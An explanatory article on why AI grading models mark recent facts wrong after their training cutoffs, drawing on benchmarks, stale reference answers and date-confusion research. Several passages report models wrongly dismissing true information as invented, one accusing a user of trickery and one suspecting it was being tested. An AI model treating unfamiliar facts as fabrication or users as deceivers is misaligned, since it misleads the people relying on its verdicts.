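# Why AI judges mark current facts as wrong after their training cutoff

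## How a language model grades answers, and where its knowledge stops

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading of text written by other models and people. A model used this way is called a judge. Its training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because the answer became correct after that date.

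In *FALSE BUG*, a June 2025 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported a mistake by BugBot, Cursor's review bot, which checks proposed code changes for likely errors. The user's change replaced one model name, claude-3-5-sonnet-latest, with another, claude-sonnet-4-20250514. BugBot flagged the new name as invalid, on the grounds that it broke the naming conventions of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and that "Claude 4" did not exist. But Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the name among those that programs can call, and the model had come out on 22 May, about a month earlier. The complaint about conventions would have made some sense in early 2025, because Anthropic put the version number before the family name (claude-3-7-sonnet) until it reversed the order with version 4. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt left out the date.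 The post does not identify the model, so this is still a guess, but it fits the complaint well.

### What a judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the whole arrangement as one function. With their symbols spelled out, it is:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type, criteria, item, references)

E is the judge. The item is the text being evaluated, which for a factual question is the question and someone's answer to it. The criteria tell the judge what to look for, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The references are optional. The judge returns a result (a label, a score or a ranking), often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement. BugBot received a code change and no reference, and returned the label "bug" with an explanation.

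The "type" input determines whether the judge grades one answer or several. In pointwise grading, the judge takes a single answer and returns a result such as "correct" or "4 out of 5". In pairwise grading, it takes two answers to the same question and returns a preference. Li and colleagues warn against treating the two formats as interchangeable, because a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then choose B when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. When the question concerns a recent fact, a pointwise judge can fail a correct answer, while a pairwise judge can pick the out-of-date answer over the current one.

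When the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge mostly has to check whether the answer being graded agrees with it. Without a reference, the judge has to decide for itself what a correct answer is, and according to the survey, this works poorly where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. References are a natural remedy for out-of-date judges because they make the grade depend less on the judge's training and more on whoever wrote the reference.

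Important decisions depend on verdicts that people rarely check one by one. Benchmark makers use judges to score thousands of free-text answers, so a judge that marks recent facts wrong pushes the best-informed models down the ranking. Companies that train models turn verdicts into rewards, and a model rewarded for stale answers will learn to give more of them. In a product like BugBot, a wrong verdict can waste a developer's time or lead someone to revert a correct change. When an older or weaker model oversees a stronger one, the stronger model will often have more recent training data, so the judge will tend to know less about recent facts than the model it checks.

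### Knowledge in the weights, and knowledge in the prompt

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. Its parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from those weights alone, without search or supplied text. Testers isolate this knowledge with closed-book questions, which give the model only the question and an instruction to answer.

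A model can also get facts from its prompt. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison published a passage from Claude's system prompt, the standing text that Anthropic places before a conversation. The passage states that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July (Willison, 2026). It adds that these events happened after the training cutoff, so the notice is the model's only source for them. An AI judge gets this kind of update only if whoever writes the grading prompt includes it.

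Many judges also deliberate, which means they generate extra reasoning text before the verdict, or the system samples several verdicts and combines them into one. Deliberation uses the same weights and prompt as a quick verdict and adds no outside information, which limits what it can contribute about a recent event.

### The declared cutoff and the effective one

Developers usually declare a cutoff date, but a model's weights don't contain everything from before that date and may contain some information from after it.

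It is not always clear what a model's cutoff date refers to. In April 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed two dates for each of its current models: the end of the training data, and a "reliable knowledge" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 these were January 2026 and August 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they were July and February 2025, and for Claude Opus 4.7 they were the same. But Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, five months before the date in the documentation. Someone probably copied the reliable-knowledge date into a sentence about training data. A person who builds a judge and looks up its cutoff could therefore find either date.

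The alternative is to measure where a model's knowledge stops. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test built from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date on which a particular actor died. This left roughly seven questions a week over nearly five years. Each tested model answers every question without access to outside sources and may reply "I don't know". Each answer gets a score from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. An algorithm called PELT then divides the timeline at dates where the average score shifts, adding a division only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty.

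The grader in this set-up is itself an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose own knowledge ends around July 2024 by the benchmark's measurement. When given reference answers, it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But Pęzik and colleagues caution that their grader could score a wrong answer highly even when given the correct one. For example, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, although the reference answer gives his date of death as 21 March 2025. Such errors seem too rare to change the measured cutoffs. For one model that they examined closely, only 20 of 252 answers about events after its cutoff got full marks, including lucky guesses.

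Some models' measured cutoffs roughly match their declared ones. The score for Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averages about 1.7 until late 2024 and then collapses, in line with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. But OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose score falls from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months earlier. Asking models for their cutoffs is also unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021, and Grok-4 gives a date about a year too early. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found a similar mismatch for individual facts. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the dated economic facts that they used to measure knowledge, but chose an option stating that it knew the value only 38% of the time.

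### Several cutoffs in one model

Claude Sonnet 4's average score in *LLMLagBench* drops twice, from 1.25 up to February 2023 to 0.93 until December 2024, and then to 0.05. Over the same three periods, the share of questions it declines to answer rises from 29% to 47% to 95%. Pęzik and colleagues tentatively suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect phases of training, with a large first round on data up to early 2023 followed by further training on a smaller selection of newer text.

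That may be right for some models, but the paper's own results give a reason to doubt it. At least eleven of the models with more than one break, from nine different companies, have their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. A change in the questions, or in how much the web wrote about the events behind them, would explain the coincidence more easily. The strongest models on the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, show no dip in early 2023, as one would expect if the questions simply began to cover more obscure events. The final breaks are much better evidence of a cutoff, since they fall on different dates for different models and usually come with a jump in refusals.

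There is stronger evidence for a different kind of partial cutoff, in which a model's knowledge stops earlier for some subjects than for others. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a declared cutoff of December 2023, and its last break on news events comes in September 2023. But its accuracy drops to chance after mid-2021 on the facts that Qian and colleagues used (monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions in the United States). A plausible reason is that thousands of pages report a famous death, while very few repeat a share's month-end closing price.

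Current models show the same spread. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American finance and looked for the month in which accuracy reaches its lowest level. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that month is June 2026 overall, which matches the cutoff Anthropic declared. Split by subject, it is March for the movements of whole markets, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic data and policy. OpenAI declared a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy reaches its lowest level only in June, so its training included at least some information about May. On this evidence, the declared cutoff of a 2026 model is usually accurate to within a few months, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's training covered a particular fact.

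### Why the last months are thin

Knowledge also tends to fade before it stops. On the public leaderboard of the news benchmark, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues break the scores down by month. Here are three models, lined up by the cutoff that the leaderboard lists as declared:

| Model (declared cutoff) | 8 months before | 6 months before | 4 months before | 2 months before | Cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
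| Gemini 3 Pro (January 2025) | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (August 2025) | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each cell covers only about thirty questions, so small fluctuations are not meaningful, but the overall decline is clear. GPT-5 has lost half its score by two months before its declared cutoff, and Claude Opus 4.5 has lost more than half by six months before. August 2025 may be when Opus 4.5's training data ends rather than when its reliable knowledge does, which would explain part of its early decline. Gemini 3 Pro's score holds up until the last two months before its cutoff, then drops sharply.

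Part of the reason is probably that people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. If it happened in the last month before the cutoff, follow-up articles, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions have had only a few weeks to accumulate.

The composition of training data makes this worse. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs, measured how well various open models predicted monthly versions of some 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. The month whose text a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For the RedPajama models this was mid-2019, although their training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. New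 web crawls contain many old pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ by a few characters.

Two versions of the Pythia models also support this reading. The first was trained on a dataset that deliberately includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and its effective cutoff is sharply at March 2020. The second was trained with the duplicates removed, and its effective cutoff is earlier and no longer sharp. So how often a version of a fact appears in the training data matters, and the newest version gets no extra weight.

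These models are old and fairly small, and developers may have become better at favouring recent text since, but the fade has not gone away. In tests by Li and colleagues, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 starts to slip in October 2025, eight months before it reaches its floor in June 2026. A judge built on that model could lack a fact from early 2026 that its declared cutoff suggests it should have.

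## What counts as a staleness error

A judge whose knowledge ends in early 2025 makes many mistakes that have nothing to do with its age. A wrong verdict is a staleness error only if it meets three conditions:

1. The verdict is wrong by the facts as they stood on the date that the question is about.
2. The belief behind the verdict (what the model would state from its weights) was true at the judge's training cutoff, or was a reasonable conclusion from what was public by then.
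3. Current information would have changed the verdict.

BugBot's complaint about claude-sonnet-4-20250514 meets all three, if the user was right that the bot ran on an older model. The flag was wrong but would have been right before Claude 4's release, and including Anthropic's current model list in the prompt would very likely have prevented the error.

Small changes to the example show why each condition is needed. If the developer had misspelled the name as "claude-sonet-4", BugBot could have flagged it on the same outdated grounds and been right, so there would be no error. If BugBot had flagged the name on the grounds that Anthropic makes no models called Claude, that belief would have been false at any plausible cutoff. And if BugBot flagged every change to a model name, whatever list the prompt contained, the error would come from excessive strictness, which a newer list can't fix.

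The third condition can be tested by adding the missing fact to the prompt and running the judge again. But a changed verdict alone is weak evidence, because irrelevant changes to the prompt can also change verdicts. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models, on tasks whose answers do not depend on the date. When they changed one plausible date to another, a median of 6.6% of test items switched between correct and incorrect, and an AI judge's verdicts also shifted. Anyone running this test should therefore also try adding an irrelevant fact, and check that it changes fewer verdicts than the relevant one.

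### Three forms of the error

BugBot treated something new as made up, and AI judges can make the same mistake about any recent product, publication or event. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models could tell whether references in scientific papers were real, and most too readily flagged papers published after their training cutoff as fake. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a writer asking Google's Gemini 3 to work on a draft in November 2025. The model treated the draft as fiction, partly because it mistook GPT-5, released about three months earlier, for a fictional model.

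Staleness errors can appear very soon after an event. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test in which the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened in January 2026. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. It was answering a question rather than grading, but a judge with the same weights and no search would probably mark a true report of the capture as false.

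A judge can also have learned an older version of a fact and choose it over the current one. The 2024 survey that supplied the formula for a judge gave an early, hypothetical example. Two models answer a question about COVID-19, one using the World Health Organization's updated guidelines and the other using outdated guidelines from 2020. A judge that has not learned of the update may choose the 2020 answer as more accurate. The survey did not test this, and a real judge might choose the older answer because it was longer or better written. Checking whether staleness caused the choice would require putting the current guidelines in the prompt and seeing whether the verdict changed.

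In pointwise grading, a judge that relies on a superseded fact can wrongly reject the current answer, wrongly accept the old one, or do both. Wrongly accepted answers are probably harder to notice, since few people complain about a pass. Judges can also err in the opposite direction. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that they favour responses merely labelled as recent.

Finally, the judge may have every fact it needs except today's date. Suppose an answer written and graded in December 2026 gives the age of a woman born in March 1990 as 36. A judge that assumes it is December 2024 will calculate 34 and mark the answer wrong. If an answer correctly says that a permit valid until June 2026 has expired, the judge will reject that too.

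Models make this mistake. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model without an internet connection. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it accused him of trickery when he told it the year. In the LessWrong writer's case, the system prompt stated the date, 18 November 2025, but the model treated it as an imagined future.

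Many open models come with a template, a piece of code that formats each request and automatically inserts the current date, so often nobody has chosen the date that a judge receives. None of the eleven evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues audited sets a fixed date by default.

Questions about "the latest version" of something combine these problems. A judge given the date December 2026 can infer that there is probably a newer version than the latest one in its training data, but it can't infer the new version's name.

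### Reasoning slips and obscure facts

A judge that has the woman's date of birth and today's date, but still calculates her age as 35, has made a reasoning error. More information would not help it, though a more careful calculation might. The judge that used 2024 as the current year subtracted correctly but started from the wrong year.

Ignorance of an old but obscure fact is harder to tell from staleness, because the judge may give the same verdict in both cases ("no such paper exists"). Nearly all the real papers in Kim and colleagues' main test set date from 2021 to 2023, before the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 ended, yet that model flagged 70% of them as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5%. Staleness can't explain DeepSeek's errors on papers that had been public for years. The model probably either hadn't memorised them or was too quick to flag citations in general. So a judge's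 rejection of a new paper is weak evidence of staleness until one knows how often the judge rejects comparable old ones.

Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, so a judge may lack a fact that was already public. This makes staleness errors harder to distinguish from other gaps in knowledge. It makes sense to count errors about such facts as staleness errors, since the model lacks them mainly because they were new. A newer version of the same model would probably have learned them, whereas it may never learn a fact that hardly anyone writes about.

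### Stale reference answers

Sometimes the judge's knowledge is current and the reference answer is out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people, with China as the reference answer. India has since overtaken China, so a judge that follows the reference will mark the correct answer wrong. A newer judge that follows the reference will make the same error, so fixing it requires correcting the reference.

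Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in *When Benchmarks Age*. They used five popular question-answering benchmarks and eight models released in 2023 and 2024: four of Meta's Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models, Ministral-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, they then ran an automated search of Wikipedia and the wider web to look for each question's current answer. They also used a language model to decide whether two answers stated the same fact.

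Let N be the number of time-sensitive questions in a benchmark. For each question, let r be the reference answer, m the tested model's answer, and c the current answer from the search. The three measures are then:

- Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions where r ≠ c) / N
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number where m = c and m ≠ r) / N
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (number where m = c) / N − (number where m = r) / N

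The drift score is the share of reference answers that are out of date. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong for it. The gap is positive when a model's answers match current facts more often than they match the benchmark's answers. A reviewer of the paper calculated the last column of the table by multiplying the share of time-sensitive questions by the drift score.

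| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Dataset Drift Score | Evaluation Misleading Rate, lowest to highest model | Outdated share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% | 7.2% |
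| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% | 3.2% |

About 70% of the Temporal Alignment Gaps were positive. The gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model is marked correct for an outdated answer, because questions on which it matches both the current and the outdated answer cancel out. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the gap is 13 points and the misleading rate is 24%, so the model was marked correct for outdated answers on about 11% of the questions.

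Stale references can also hide differences between models. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the references 73% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's matched 70% of the time. When scored against current answers, GPT-4o-mini got 78% and Llama-3.1-8B got 58%.

BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, and many of these passages are out of date too. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B fell from +2.7 to −12.2 points, as the model adopted the outdated facts in them.

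The drift scores are somewhat doubtful, because two of them conflict with the paper's other results. The reported drift for BoolQ is 63.8%, but GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of those questions and the reference on 73.3%, so it must have matched both on at least 51%. BoolQ's answers are yes or no, so when one answer matched both, the reference was still correct. At most 49% of the references can therefore be out of date. For Natural Questions, the reported drift is 24%, but GPT-4o-mini matched exactly one of the two answers on about 35% of the questions, which implies at least that much drift. Those answers are free text, and the discrepancy might be due to the comparing model matching them inconsistently.

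A reviewer and the area chair for the submission by Jiang and colleagues objected more generally that the question selection, search and answer comparison all relied on language models, with limited human checking. The researchers replied that human annotators had spot-checked these steps and found the selection 90% accurate on 150 questions, the search 89.5% accurate on 105, and the comparison 97% accurate.

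The study's weak point is its search results. If one current answer in ten is wrong, and most of the wrong ones differ from the reference, search errors alone could add as much as ten percentage points of apparent drift. The search also biases the estimate downward, because the prompt that decided when to stop searching accepted evidence that was not the most recent, and an old search result tends to agree with an old reference. So the study makes a good case that stale references are common among time-sensitive questions, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

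The reviewer who calculated the last column argued that the damage is small, since under 3.2% of the questions in three of the five benchmarks are outdated. Jiang and colleagues answered that the bias falls on the time-sensitive questions and should be measured there. The reviewer's figure better indicates how far a model's overall score could move, but the time-sensitive questions are the ones that matter for judging which model is best informed about the present. The problem has probably grown since, because a model can lose marks this way only if it knows the current answer, and models released in 2026 know many more of the current answers.

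A stale source can outweigh other evidence in the same prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four judges on answers that cited outdated internet standards. The judges received the titles, dates and summaries of both the old document and its replacement. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught one when the prompt also included a line from an incomplete register that listed the old document as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. These were not staleness errors, because the prompt described the newer document. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that many judges instead disregard a reference when it conflicts with their own knowledge.

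### Answers that expire before grading

Suppose someone asks for Anthropic's newest Sonnet model on 1 May 2025 and gets the correct answer, "Claude 3.7 Sonnet". A judge with a March 2025 cutoff grades the answer on 1 June, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4, and passes it. Whether this is a staleness error depends on which date the answer is judged against. If the grade is meant to measure the answering model's performance, it is fair to use the date of the question, and the judge is right to pass the answer, although it would also have passed the same answer to a question asked in June. If the answer is on a help page that people still read, it has to be true when it is graded, and the pass is a false acceptance caused by staleness.

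If a task deliberately sets an earlier cutoff date, a judge makes no error by failing a true answer that relies on later knowledge. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), for example, includes a grading prompt for models that must reason as if it were a fixed date in the past. The grader receives an event, its true date and the cutoff date. If the event came after the cutoff, the grader must mark any answer that relies on knowledge of it as wrong, even if it is true.

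So whoever sets up the judge needs to choose the date and state it. The test by Shah and colleagues does this by asking which document specifies a given subject as of a certain date. The same citation is right for a date before the document was replaced and wrong for a later one. When given both documents but no register, three of the four judges did not object to any of the 48 citations that were still current on the stated date, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly objected to three. In an earlier pilot, a 32-billion-parameter open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date, so it would have scored very well on a test that contained only outdated answers.

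### Questions that do not give a date

An undated question in the present tense usually asks about the present, so "Which country has the most people?" calls for the current answer. A judge makes a staleness error if it marks "India" wrong because its information is out of date.

Other undated questions are less clear. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* collects questions that name a month but no year. Most people would take "in December" to mean the most recent December, but models often answer as if the question were about the distant past. A question about Black people in Alabama "in June" drew answers about segregation and the Jim Crow laws. Suppose a judge reads the Obama question this way and fails the answer "no". The verdict is wrong on the ordinary reading, but the error comes from misreading the question, not from missing recent information.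 Obama left office in January 2017, long before the cutoff of any current judge.

Some questions have two equally reasonable readings. One of the internet standards in the test by Shah and colleagues describes version 1 of a protocol, and formally updates an older document without replacing it. The publisher's register lists the older document as still in force, so an answer that cites it counts as correct. All four judges flagged the older document as replaced. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who asks which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one. It's better to rewrite such an ambiguous question, or drop it from the test, than to record the verdict as an error of any kind.

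## How missing knowledge becomes a wrong verdict

If the Cursor user guessed right, BugBot's training data contained nothing about Claude 4. That gap alone does not explain the verdict, because a judge can still accept an unfamiliar name or reply that it cannot tell. BugBot instead concluded that the model did not exist, in effect treating the gap as evidence. This inference is hard to condemn outright, because it is usually right for older claims.

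Inferring that a claim is false because you have seen no evidence for it is known as the argument from ignorance, and logic textbooks often call it a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) defended some versions as ordinary inductive reasoning and described the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. The argument is stronger when you would be more likely to have seen evidence if the claim were true. Someone who follows football closely and has never heard of a World Cup final between Norway and Japan can safely conclude that there wasn't one. But if that person had just spent two months without news, not having heard about a match last week would be no evidence that it didn't happen.

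### What a missing memory is worth

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. When a judge has no memory of a claim:

odds that the claim is true = odds before checking memory × P(no memory if true) / P(no memory if false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the claims a judge sees are true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The judge recalls 90% of true claims from before its cutoff and never recalls a false one. If it doesn't recall a claim from before the cutoff, the odds that the claim is true fall to 0.4 to 1, because the judge fails to recall 10% of true claims and all false ones. The claim is then 29% likely to be true, so the judge is right to reject it.

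The judge remembers no claims from after its cutoff, true or invented, so not remembering one is no evidence either way, and the claim is still 80% likely to be true.

If the judge can't tell which case it is in and considers both equally likely, the chance of finding no memory of a true claim is halfway between 0.1 and 1, or 0.55. The odds that the claim is true become 2.2 to 1, or 69%. This is closer to 80% than to 29% because a missing memory is also a sign that the claim is recent.

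With these figures, the judge should lean towards rejection only if it initially gave the claim less than a one-in-six chance of postdating its cutoff. But a judge that assumes its training ended last week will put that chance close to zero for almost any claim about the past.

The 80% matters as well. A judge grading a strong model should expect most answers to be right, while a judge grading a weak one should not. The table gives the probability that an unremembered claim is true for three starting points:

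| Share of claims that are true | Judge is sure the claim predates its cutoff | Judge gives even odds | Judge is sure the claim postdates its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 35% | 50% |
| 80% | 29% | 69% | 80% |
| 95% | 66% | 91% | 95% |

When half of the claims are false, even a judge that correctly identifies a claim as recent can do no better than chance, and any doubt about the date makes it more likely to reject the claim. The judge should accept the claim regardless of its estimate of the date when 95% of the claims are true.

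Assuming that a judge remembers 90% of true claims is also optimistic for many subjects. If it remembers only half of the true claims from the last months before its cutoff, which its training data covers thinly, a claim from those months that it doesn't remember is still 67% likely to be true. The same applies to obscure facts of any age. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrongly flagged so many older papers in the test by Kim and colleagues, may have treated not remembering a paper as much stronger evidence against it than it was.

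The philosopher Sanford Goldberg described when people can reliably reason that they would have heard about something by now if it were true. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on his account. A source must cover the subject reliably and have had enough time to report, and the person must be in a position to pick up the report. An AI judge's source is its training data, which had no time to report facts from after the cutoff and very little time to report those from the final weeks before it. Pedersen and Kallestrup also agree with another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, that news must spread beyond whoever first reports it. News that appears only in a single press release from the last week of the training data has not spread that far.

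Often the judge lacks the current fact and has learned an older one that conflicts with it. For example, it learned who ran a company at its cutoff, and the answer names someone else. How much weight the older fact deserves depends on how much time has passed. Suppose companies replace their chief executive every five years on average, at a constant rate. The chance that a given company has done so is about 2% one month after the cutoff and 45% after three years. A judge working from the one-month figure will confidently reject the new name, which would be reasonable if only one month had passed.

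### Steady rejections

Real models lean towards rejecting at least some true claims they can't remember. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current-events pages about events of 2024 and 2025, all of which came after the training cutoffs of the seven models tested. The study kept only claims that the models got wrong without evidence, so the results can't show how often models make this error, but they do show how consistently a model repeats it. GPT-4o-mini rejected 86% of the claims in all ten runs, Microsoft's Phi-4 rejected 95%, DeepSeek-V3 51%, and Mistral-7B 33%, the lowest of the seven.

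A judge that decided by coin toss would reject a claim ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. But the researchers ran the models at a low temperature, a setting that makes output less random and so exaggerates slight leanings. A model that would normally give a one-word verdict of "false" 70% of the time would do so about 94% of the time at that setting, and would reject the claim in all ten runs more often than not. The results are therefore good evidence that the models leaned systematically towards "false" on these claims, but weaker evidence that they were confident.

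Models accept some claims that their training data can't confirm. In one example from the same paper, GPT-4o-mini accepted a claim that Everton, an English football club, played its last match at its old stadium on 18 May 2025, although the model gave its cutoff as October 2023. The model had information about the planned move to a new stadium and judged the date plausible. The verdict was right, but the model would probably also have accepted a wrong date, such as 11 May.

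### Why judges assume that little time has passed

A language model has no clock, so unless someone supplies the current date, it has to infer it from its training text, all of which predates the cutoff.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the result in two ways. First, they gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there", with different years, and recorded whether the models continued in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). A model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. They tested 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. On average, the implied present was about ten months away from the training cutoff. It was one or two years before the cutoff year for eight of the 13 models,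 and later than the cutoff year for only one.

The researchers also asked models for the current year. The base versions of OLMo 2, a family of small open models with a cutoff in 2023, gave scattered answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, the models answered 2023 to every version of the question. That was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those examples, the model gave the current year as 2223. If models learn the current year from fine-tuning examples, a developer that reuses examples from an earlier model may teach a new one that the present is earlier than its newest facts imply.

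A date in the prompt readily changes the year that most of these models state, but it usually has little effect on their verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test verdicts on facts, so the claim that either sense of the present affects grading is an inference. The inference is plausible, because a judge that places the present near its cutoff has little reason to allow for facts it missed.

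This assumption is already wrong when a model comes out, and the error grows the longer the model stays in use. Gemini 3 Pro's declared cutoff was ten months before its release. Benchmark makers have a reason to keep an old judge for years, since replacing it makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

Putting a date in the claim may not help. If a judge treats 2024 as the present, a claim that something happened in March 2026 appears to describe a future event in the past tense, and the natural explanation is that someone made it up.

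### Gemini 3's disbelief

Gemini 3 often reasoned in this way. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that when Andrej Karpathy tested the model a day before its release in November 2025, it accepted the year only after it went online, and then wrote that it was suffering from "temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users then described similar arguments with language models, including over who held political office.

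Besides the newsletter draft that Gemini 3 took for fiction, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a separate chat in which the user asked the model to find recent news and then asked whether it was being tested. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 denied that Gemini 3 existed. It made the same inference about itself that BugBot seems to have made about Claude 4. A model's training data usually contains little or nothing about its own release, so every new model could make this mistake.

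Search access did not solve the problem. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the United States Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning first treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it labeled GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, though both are real. In response to a question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning included the possibilities that its clock was wrong or that the user wanted a forecast written as news.

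Bayes' rule helps explain why more evidence may not correct a model's mistake about the date. Suppose a model assigns a tiny probability to the present being 2026, and a larger one to someone having written a fictional 2026 to test it. Search results full of unfamiliar events fit both explanations, so they do little to change the relative probability of the two, and the model may treat each surprising detail as another sign of fiction.

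The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so a model can doubt the date without reaching a wrong verdict. But Gemini had search results for these questions. A judge that doubts the date and has no search can rely only on its outdated knowledge.

### Where the disbelief comes from

An experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests that fine-tuning, and not just the training cutoff, can make models doubt the current date. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) tested for what it called date confusion with 800 prompts asking models to summarise documents dated 2026. An AI judge checked each summary, and the reasoning behind it, for doubt that the year really was 2026. The score was the percentage of attempts that showed such doubt.

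Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after supervised fine-tuning, but OLMo 3 did not. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training, changing only the responses that it learned to imitate. The date confusion persisted with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with OLMo 3's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The researchers saw the same pattern with responses from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. In general, models with more date confusion passed more of it on through their responses, although the trained model always showed less than the model it imitated.

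All these versions started from the same base model, with the same knowledge and cutoff, so missing knowledge isn't enough to make a model insist that the year is wrong. The model also has to learn how to react to an unfamiliar date. Gemini seems to have learned much of its reaction from the responses of other Gemini models.

The researchers identified the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to those prompts and OLMo's to the rest was enough to produce date confusion, while using OLMo's for the 734 and Gemini's for the rest prevented it. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and trained on Gemini's responses to the rest, the confusion hardly changed.

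Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini's disbelief about unfamiliar dates comes most strongly from responses about dates, but also fits the rest of the model's character, so the model falls back on it when no example teaches otherwise. The team could not tell whether this explanation is right or whether milder traces of disbelief in the remaining responses were enough to cause the behaviour. In either case, adding examples of a model calmly accepting an unfamiliar date would probably work better than removing examples of disbelief.

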